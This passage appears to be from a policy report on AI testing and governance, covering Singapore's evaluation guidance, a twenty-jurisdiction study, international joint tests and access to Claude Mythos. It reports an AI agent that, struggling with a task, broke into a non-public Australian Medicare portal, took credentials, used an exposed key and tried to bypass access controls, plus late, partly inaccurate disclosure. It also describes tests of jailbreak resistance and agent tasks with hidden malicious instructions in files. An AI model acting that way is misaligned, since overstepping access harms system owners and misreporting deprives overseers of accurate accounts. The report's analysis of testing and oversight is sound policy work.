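One of the applications, at Changi General Hospital, reads reports from colonoscopies and the laboratory analysis that follows. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps. It then writes a summary and uses an American medical guideline to recommend when the patient should have another examination.

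The simplest test compares the finished summary with one that a medical expert considers correct. A language model can score how closely the two match, but it might give a high score to a summary that gets everything right except the number of polyps. The testing firm, SoftServe, therefore added two checks inside the application. It compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and it ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed set of rules, to determine what the recommendation should have been.

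Suppose a patient has five small polyps, and the guideline recommends another colonoscopy after three years. With only two polyps, the recommended interval would be seven to ten years. The checks could then distinguish four results.

| What the application does | Is the recommendation right? | Are the facts right? | Does the recommendation follow from the extracted facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds five polyps, recommends three years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
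| Finds two, recommends seven to ten years | No | No | Yes |
| Finds five, recommends seven to ten years | No | Yes | No |
| Finds two, recommends three years | Yes | No | No |

The application misreads the reports in the second row and misapplies the guideline in the third, so the hospital would need to fix a different step in each case. In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. A test that checked only the recommendation would pass this result, but the mistakes might not cancel out for the next patient.

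Simple scripts can do both extra checks without a language model. The decision-tree check doesn't need an expert's answer either, so the hospital could in principle run it on every new report and alert a doctor to any disagreement. It would still miss the error in the second row, because the recommendation is consistent with the wrong facts. A doctor would have to notice that error by reading the original report.

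### What the guidance took from the pilot

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidelines, after more than 60 companies commented in a consultation. The 2025 draft covered invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through malicious prompts, and version 1.0 added bias in decisions.

The guidelines recommend testing the parts of an application even when its final answers look right. An application might retrieve the wrong documents and still answer correctly. Testers can examine one part by itself, or switch it off and see what changes. IMDA suggests public benchmarks for some risks, including several it is developing on Singaporean and South-East Asian facts, law and culture. It suggests none for biased decisions, because fairness depends on what the application is deciding.

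IMDA advises using at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application gets 1% of answers wrong, 50 prompts have about a 39% chance of revealing an error, and 200 have about an 87% chance. Finding rarer errors takes far more prompts. The guidelines repeat a mistaken claim from the pilot's report that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of failure, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing one, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

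Each organisation also sets its own pass mark. That is sensible for products as different as a medical tool and an airport chatbot, but a hospital could choose an easy standard and truthfully claim to have met it. Singapore's institute accepts that results from different applications are hard to compare. China's national standard avoids this problem by setting the same pass marks for every service, though its tests provide much less information about whether a particular product does its job.

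### Singapore among twenty jurisdictions

Singapore is not unusual in relying on voluntary guidance. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in places that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Their sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the EU, with France and Germany also counted separately for their national rules. They chose these jurisdictions for their range, so the sample doesn't represent every country without a frontier developer.

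For this August 2026 working paper, the researchers examined laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July, leaving out defence and national security. They kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or dealt with risks specific to it. They recorded each relevant section as a provision, noting who had to do what and whether the law made it compulsory. A language model proposed many entries, the researchers checked them against the original texts, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

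The provisions cover four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks
- evaluating AI or verifying claims about it
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Counting provisions shows how much governments have written rather than how strict their rules are, since a long guideline can produce more entries than a short law. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to appear to have the most complete rules.

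Evaluation is the subject of 136 provisions, but only six are in binding law. Binding evaluation duties on model developers are very rare, though the paper is inconsistent about whether any exist outside the EU. Its abstract says there are none, but its findings include Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty.

Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents. They cover all four areas, but only one is about assessing large-scale risks. Three of the documents are binding law, but none requires developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as countries that publish test methods without requiring anyone to use them. The firmest commitment they found on evaluation was the government's promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself. The government has since helped run joint tests with other countries.

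### Old regulators and testers without powers

Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. Only nine are counted as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are testing institutes with no enforcement powers, including the UK's.

An advantage of making an existing regulator responsible for AI is that it already knows which companies it supervises. A financial regulator, for example, can ask banks at their next inspection whether they have followed its advice. An expert who reviewed the findings for the United Arab Emirates said that a bank there could risk its licence by ignoring the central bank's AI guidance, even though the guidance is not formally law. A Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The 22% figure may therefore understate how much governments can get companies to do.

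The disadvantage is that older rules were written for older problems and can miss new ones. Suppose a new version of a model makes a bank's assistant give worse investment advice to elderly customers. The bank may not have to report this, because there has been no data breach, system failure or suspicious transaction. If the same thing happens at five banks, perhaps no one will realise that the model is the common cause. In the 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining incident reports from different companies to look for such patterns.

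Testing and enforcement also usually belong to different bodies. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that reliance on older institutions may help explain this separation. They think countries could give test results legal consequences without waiting for an international agreement.

Singapore could do some of this without any power over foreign developers. A health or financial regulator with suitable powers could require a hospital or bank to test an application, share the results, and stop using it if it fails. This would also partly address the problem of companies setting their own pass marks, because the regulator could reject one that was too low. But companies might then be less open with testers, which the pilot avoided by leaving the results with the participants.

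### South Korea's two kinds of duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets one group of duties for models and another for high-impact uses, such as hiring, lending and healthcare. The duties for models apply only if training took at least 10²⁶ operations and the model also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. The EU presumes systemic risk above a threshold one-tenth as high, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

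A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the EU's presumption but not South Korea's rules for the largest models. If a firm used that model to screen CVs in Seoul, South Korea's rules for high-impact uses could still apply.

Schwab and colleagues included South Korea because, according to published estimates, no company based there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For now, the duty based on computing power can apply only to foreign developers. The Act may still be useful if a Korean company reaches that level, but South Korea currently has the same problem as other countries without frontier developers.

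### Whether to regulate models or their use

Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that countries where no frontier model is built should concentrate on how organisations use AI. He points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically difficult. He also argues that the US government won't let other countries constrain an industry it considers strategically important. On this view, countries that try to control foreign models waste effort they could have put into overseeing how their own hospitals and banks use AI.

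The AI Office's first requests for information are some evidence against his view, though it is too early to know what they will achieve. A small country would have a harder time than the EU because a developer would lose less by leaving its market.

The argument for regulating models is that a country regulating only products has to deal with the same fault in one application after another. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, depends largely on its training data and later tuning.

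The two sides also disagree about whether one country's rules can change a model that a company sells worldwide. One view in the research that Schwab and colleagues review is that a developer can write extra documents for European customers and sell everyone else the same model without them. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. Both can be right, because a duty to write a report is easier to limit to one market than a duty to retrain a model.

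Most of the 20 jurisdictions have already done roughly what Leicht recommends. Their rules mainly concern public services, online platforms, financial firms and other users of AI. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on providers, but none had become law by the end of July 2026.

Governments can influence models by setting conditions on the AI systems they buy. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires tests before a system goes into service and again after a major update to its model. A developer that wants government customers has a reason to supply evidence for these tests, even if no Japanese law requires it to. Several countries asking for the same evidence would have more influence than one.

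Purchasing rules are much less useful against someone who wants to use a model in a cyberattack, because an attacker can use a product that no public body has approved. To find out how dangerous the model is, these countries have to test it themselves or rely on tests by the developer or another government.

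## Joint testing and information sharing between countries

A country that relies on another government's tests has to see the results and judge whether they apply at home. The main forum for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where testing before release is compulsory, is not a member.

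The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed its name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network publishes guidance and papers and organises joint tests. It can't order a developer to hand over a model, approve a product, or require one member to accept another's results.

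In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which includes advice on how to choose benchmarks, keep logs, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. The last of these matters for comparisons, since two institutes may report different abilities for the same model only because one tried harder to get it to perform well. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

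The Network's members have different aims for it. NIST (2026), which houses America's CAISI, wrote in February that the centre would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

### The joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether it invented answers, and its ability in different languages. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. Nine of the ten members took part in both, the exception being the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models.

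| | Early 2025 | July 2025, data leaks and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Items per language | Up to 699 questions | 156 tasks |
| Average result for each model | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed |
| How often AI judges disagreed with people | Up to 18.9% of the time | 15% to 36% for one judge, 23% to 41% for the other |

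*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on the first of these two exercises. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes translated the questions or checked machine translations, and Singapore put them to both models in every language. A third model judged the answers, and staff at the institutes checked them in the languages they knew. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm.

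Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best-scoring language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the part on data leaks and fraud, which Singapore led. Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed by refusing them. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not transfer real money.

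Pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages for the larger model and from about 14% to 35% for the smaller one. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing or being unable to complete an innocent task. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks, partly because of faults in the tools. The samples were also small. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from chance alone.

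In the third joint testing exercise, the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The British institute's account of the Network's work in July 2026 doesn't mention a fourth exercise.

### Whether a result holds in another country

Neither exercise produced a simple rule for predicting a model's behaviour in one language from its behaviour in another. In the tests of agents, the larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not. A Korean evaluator therefore can't estimate a model's score in Korean by subtracting a fixed amount from its English score.

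Scores in different languages aren't necessarily comparable, even when the same software judges the answers. In the early 2025 exercise, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, which is more than the gap between English and any other language. One question asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what a successful test required and added some legal cautions. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the cautions, while the human checker thought it encouraged the test. In the later exercise, both AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

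The right answer can also depend on local law. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese answers as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. One question was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016 but lasts in Britain until the end of 2035, so evaluators in the two countries should mark the same answer differently.

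The exercises provide less evidence about differences in test software, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone with its own toolkit, Moonshot. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent enough results in the early 2025 exercise, and Japan and Australia also ran independent tests with slightly different set-ups. In the later exercise, South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the agents' safety.

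Small design faults affected the tests of agents. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept some of the real site's commands, so agents that used those commands made errors. Another institute with a more accurate simulation might have rated the same agent as safer. This is a practical reason to report the test conditions with each score, as Vishwarupe and colleagues advise.

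### Who could test Claude Mythos

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. The 2025 exercises avoided this problem in part by using open models, which anyone could download. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, most of them American companies, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

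The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and it published its results the same month. The European Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing a cyber version of GPT-5.5 with the EU's AI Office.

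Several things made it harder for the Commission to get access. The British institute had more experience with cyber tests, and the AI Office's enforcement powers did not start until August. A Commission spokesperson said it would then use those powers to secure access if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. American officials had also blocked wider distribution because of security risks, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*.

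Even with its powers in force, the AI Office might have had trouble getting access to Mythos. The AI Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that a model offered to a few American organisations was not on that market. Anthropic later extended Mythos to 150 more companies in 15 countries, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. If any of those companies were EU firms, Anthropic's argument would have become weaker.

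In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos. They then argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to any access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model, but Anthropic did not give it the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

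Britain's better position also depended on Washington. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, saying that only a group of US organisations could use it. The request to hold back new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

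Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that it had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the Trump administration withdrew its request, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the British AI minister partly credited the reversal to a summit with King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had talked. By December the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

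Training comparable models at home would avoid this dependence but isn't realistic for most governments. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Daniel Privitera, founder of the German non-profit KIRA, told Politico that Europe had no plan to secure access to the most advanced models, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports.

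### How the division of work gets in the way

Cooperation is easiest between bodies that do the same job, but a body's closest counterpart abroad often does a different job. The AI Office tests models, as the British institute does, but it can also fine the companies that make them. A developer that voluntarily lets the British institute test a model may object to the findings going to an authority that could use them against it. In the Mythos talks, ENISA was the EU body that eventually got access. It knows about cyberattacks but doesn't enforce the rules for models.

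Authorities that assess applications can find it even harder to share information. If the Spanish authority in the CV-screening case wanted to warn a British counterpart about the tool, it might not find one, since no British regulator is responsible for AI in recruitment. The authority could write to the data protection regulator or the equality commission, but either might consider most of the evidence outside its remit.

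The EU's internal division of powers also complicates information sharing. The Commission represents the EU in the Network, but under the EU treaties each member state remains responsible for its own national security. France also has its own seat, and its institute, INESIA, works under the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. A government with a secret finding about a model's cyber abilities might prefer to share it with France, even though only the Commission's AI Office could use the AI Act to make the provider fix the model. The other 26 member states have no separate seat and may learn less than France or the Commission.

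Confidentiality limits what countries can share even after a test. An institute that gets a model through a private agreement can't pass on the developer's secrets without permission. The Network's own reports also leave out some details. Vij and colleagues name the two open models they tested but don't reveal which results belong to which, although the models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. A Kenyan hospital choosing between the two models would want to know which one did better, but couldn't find out from the report.

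In a paper for the Network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold successful methods of breaking safeguards and test questions about weapons. Publishing these would help attackers and spoil the questions for later tests. But a foreign regulator may need these details to check the result.

Agreements between two countries can go further than the Network. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about the most advanced models and coordinate evaluations. They will also explore exchanges of staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both countries have an institute without regulatory powers, which should make cooperation easier, but neither can promise the other access to a model that an American company has given it in confidence.

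Approvals of applications often don't carry over to other countries because the laws differ. UpDoc's clearance from the FDA allows it to sell its insulin software in the United States but not in the EU, where medical devices need a separate assessment. A foreign authority could still reuse some of the evidence, such as the studies of whether patients made dangerous mistakes with UpDoc's software, but it would have to decide whether its own patients, who speak another language and use another health system, would make the same mistakes.

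### Sharing out the tests

The Network's members have begun to specialise. Australia and Canada led its research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian government, while Singapore and the UK each led part of the July 2025 exercise. Language skills are an obvious reason to divide the work. The part of the exercise on leaks and fraud tested two models on 156 tasks in nine languages. This produced about 2,800 runs for people to read, and no single institute could have read them all.

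France's institute has suggested that evaluators with few resources start with the decision a test will inform, ask which results would change it, and run a light test before a thorough one. If the Network followed this advice, it would ask regulators what they need before dividing up the subjects. Financial regulators in ten countries might all want to know how well a model can attack a bank's systems, and one good test could be enough for most of them.

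When one member specialises in a subject, the others depend on its access to models. If every member had relied on Britain for cyber tests, none of them would have had a result for Mythos 5.1. Having two institutes test each important subject would be safer, preferably with access that doesn't depend on the same government's permission, though such independence may be impossible for American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill, and other countries would depend on that goodwill indirectly.

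### Recognising each other's tests

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. A country can either let a foreign body test a product against the importing country's own rules or treat the foreign rules as good enough.

Under the AI Act, assessment bodies in another country can do the work of the EU's notified bodies if that country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. With such an agreement, a testing firm in Singapore could check a face-recognition product against EU law. Most hiring tools, though, need no outside assessment, so there would be no foreign certificate to recognise.

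The second form saves more work but can break down when one side changes its rules. Switzerland and the EU used to recognise each other's approvals of medical devices. When stricter EU rules took effect in May 2021, the two sides had not updated their agreement, so Swiss manufacturers had to meet the requirements for companies from outside the EU. AI law is changing much faster than the law on medical devices. The EU rewrote part of its AI Act before some of the original provisions had started to apply.

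Recognition of another country's results is more promising for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of applications. Whether a model can take over a simulated company network doesn't depend on the law of the country where the test takes place. The AI Office could reasonably use a British result on this question if it knew the model version, the settings and how hard the testers had tried. Tests of what a model refuses to do are less suitable, because the acceptable answer varies with language and law.

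In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2024), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, proposes legal categories to make countries' AI rules easier to compare. He separates an AI's learning phase from its deployment for specific tasks, instead of giving general-purpose models their own legal category. He then sorts the tasks by what the AI does, such as acting autonomously, making judgments about people or generating content. Each group of tasks would have its own regulatory aims, and countries would use international standards to measure the risks.

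Under Park's framework, South Korea and Britain could keep different hiring laws but measure bias in CV-screening tools in the same way. British testers could then use part of a study done in Seoul, though they would still have to repeat it with British CVs. The framework is less convincing for cyberattacks and weapons. Models gain the ability to help with these during training, and an attacker can choose the task without a regulator's approval. Waiting until deployment to test for these abilities would be too late, so countries would still need something close to today's model-level evaluations.

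### Whether EU rules spread without an agreement

Countries would have less need to recognize each other's evaluations if developers followed one set of rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too large to leave and separate versions cost too much. For AI, it is doubtful that separate versions would cost too much.

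Retraining a model to meet EU rules would probably benefit users everywhere. But a company can more easily vary safeguards outside the weights, such as filters, checks on users and written instructions, from one country to another, and an evaluator who tested only the European version wouldn't notice.

A developer can also avoid the choice by keeping a model out of a market. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and although this was not a response to EU rules, it shows that a developer can control access by country. Leaving the EU altogether would cost the largest companies a great deal, so they are more likely to delay or restrict particular models.

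On the evidence so far, EU rules probably influence how developers train and test models worldwide, but they don't guarantee the same protection in every product. They also do little to spread information, because providers send their reports on the most advanced models to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets. A regulator outside the EU, in Nairobi for example, may benefit from safer models without seeing the evidence that they are safer.

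### An international evaluator, or a body that certifies countries

An international body could test models on behalf of every country. It would avoid repeated tests and could give the same results to Kenya and Germany, and to governments that developers have no reason to court. Like the national institutes, it would need access to unreleased models, most of which are American. The White House wanted to examine new models before even Britain could see them, so it seems very unlikely to let a body with Chinese members see them first.

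In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of models or companies. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI and check whether each government enforces them. Member countries could refuse to import goods that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting to those countries the specialised chips needed to train AI. The closest existing equivalent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee aviation but doesn't inspect each aircraft itself.

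The certifying body wouldn't need any model's weights. Each country could keep its own system, whether it has one regulator or several, as long as the system as a whole met the standard. The threat of losing trade would also give a government a reason to pass laws that its developers dislike.

The proposal has two serious weaknesses. First, if the standard required compulsory testing of the most advanced models, the United States and the United Kingdom would both fail it today, and an organisation that began by refusing to certify the United States, where most leading developers are based, might not last long. If the standard accepted voluntary tests, certification would mean little. Second, the import ban would be difficult to enforce, since customs officers can't see which model wrote a program or screened a factory's workers. A public record of the model behind each product, like the one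 China keeps for registered applications, would help, but most countries have nothing similar.

A strong version of either body has little political support. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

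*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes the more modest step of linking the existing Network with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from different regions. Countries without an institute could then have some influence over what the institutes measure. In November, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined several governments in supporting independent evaluations and a public directory of non-sensitive results. The announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

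In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with the narrower job of setting standards for containing cyber-capable models and maintaining a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Countries could contribute to the register without access to unreleased models or agreement on who should test what. It would still depend on companies noticing incidents and reporting them quickly. The Trump administration's new AI task force said that month that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but reports to the US government don't automatically reach the country where the harm occurred.

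## Australia: a foreign company's AI agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and no law clearly required it to do so even then. The model behind the agent was experimental and had no customers, so it fell outside most of the rules for both models and applications.

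### What happened, and who found out when

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It is separate from the systems that handle patients' claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

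The agent had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

Most of the early dates below come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

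| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
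| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber security and intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

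OpenAI's statement describes an internal model that the company did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", while a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentioned only an internal evaluation. It is unclear from these accounts whether the company was training the model on this task or testing it, but they agree that customers were not using the model. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI, because the government has not published the findings of its own review.

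Some of the first accounts were wrong or incomplete. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other public bodies' websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

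At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Albanese had promised that investigators would look at why government systems missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), but the public still doesn't know what they found.

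No court has tested whether OpenAI broke the law. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but a person must usually have meant to gain access without permission to commit such an offence. OpenAI says it did not intend the agent to do this.

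### Who had a duty to know or to act

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could choose whether to report a breach by one of their agents (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI has also said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training and evaluation (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Several laws require incident reporting, but this breach probably didn't meet their conditions.

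| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Did it apply to OpenAI here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving a model on the EU market | Probably not, because the model was unreleased |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks | Probably not |
| Australian privacy law | The organisation that holds the data | A personal data breach likely to cause serious harm | No |
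| Australian critical infrastructure law | Operators of certain important assets | A cyber incident affecting the asset | No, because OpenAI did not operate the portal |

Only the EU's duty depends on a company having put something on the market. California's SB 53 also covers unreleased models, but a breach that exposed aggregate statistics and injured nobody is far below its threshold. Even if it had required a report, that report would have gone to a state office in California.

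The US government had no general right to be told about the breach either. OpenAI's agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, and the Trump administration did not say until October, four months after the breach, that developers must report security incidents.

A government institute that tests models would have had little chance to prevent the breach. These institutes usually examine models that a developer plans to release, and OpenAI didn't plan to release this one. Even if an institute had tested the model and learned what it could do, it would have had no reason to know about the intrusion that night in June. The intrusion happened during OpenAI's own training and testing, which government evaluators don't normally watch.

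Australia's AI Safety Institute, launched in early 2026, had no power to demand information from OpenAI, and Services Australia did not contact the institute at first. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it hadn't, because his team had focused on confirming and fixing the problem, and offered to involve the institute the following week. The minister's representative suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the security chief soon afterwards.

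The privacy regulator's concern was whether the agent had reached personal information. If it had, Services Australia would have had to assess the breach and notify the people at risk. An audit found that between July 2019 and June 2025 the agency processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches in the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Patients might have learned of a breach much later than the government did.

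Australia's critical infrastructure rules apply to the organisations that run important systems, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* explains. In this case, the operator couldn't report the intrusion because only the foreign developer had noticed it. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after learning of the intrusion from Services Australia. In October, the Directorate's annual report listed "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

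On 18 September a briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Less than two months later the government announced a new AI safety regulator.

### What the AI Act would have required

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. But Article 2 excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

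The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Act, that term means trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, before sale, to check among other things that it meets the rules. A research exercise with a model that OpenAI never meant to sell doesn't fit that description well, even though the agent was acting on the live internet. The breach might also not count as a serious incident, because it may not have caused any of the harms in the Act's definition.

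The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a clearer deadline. A company should send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, a report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email to Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels. The Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with some foreign regulators but doesn't require it to warn them.

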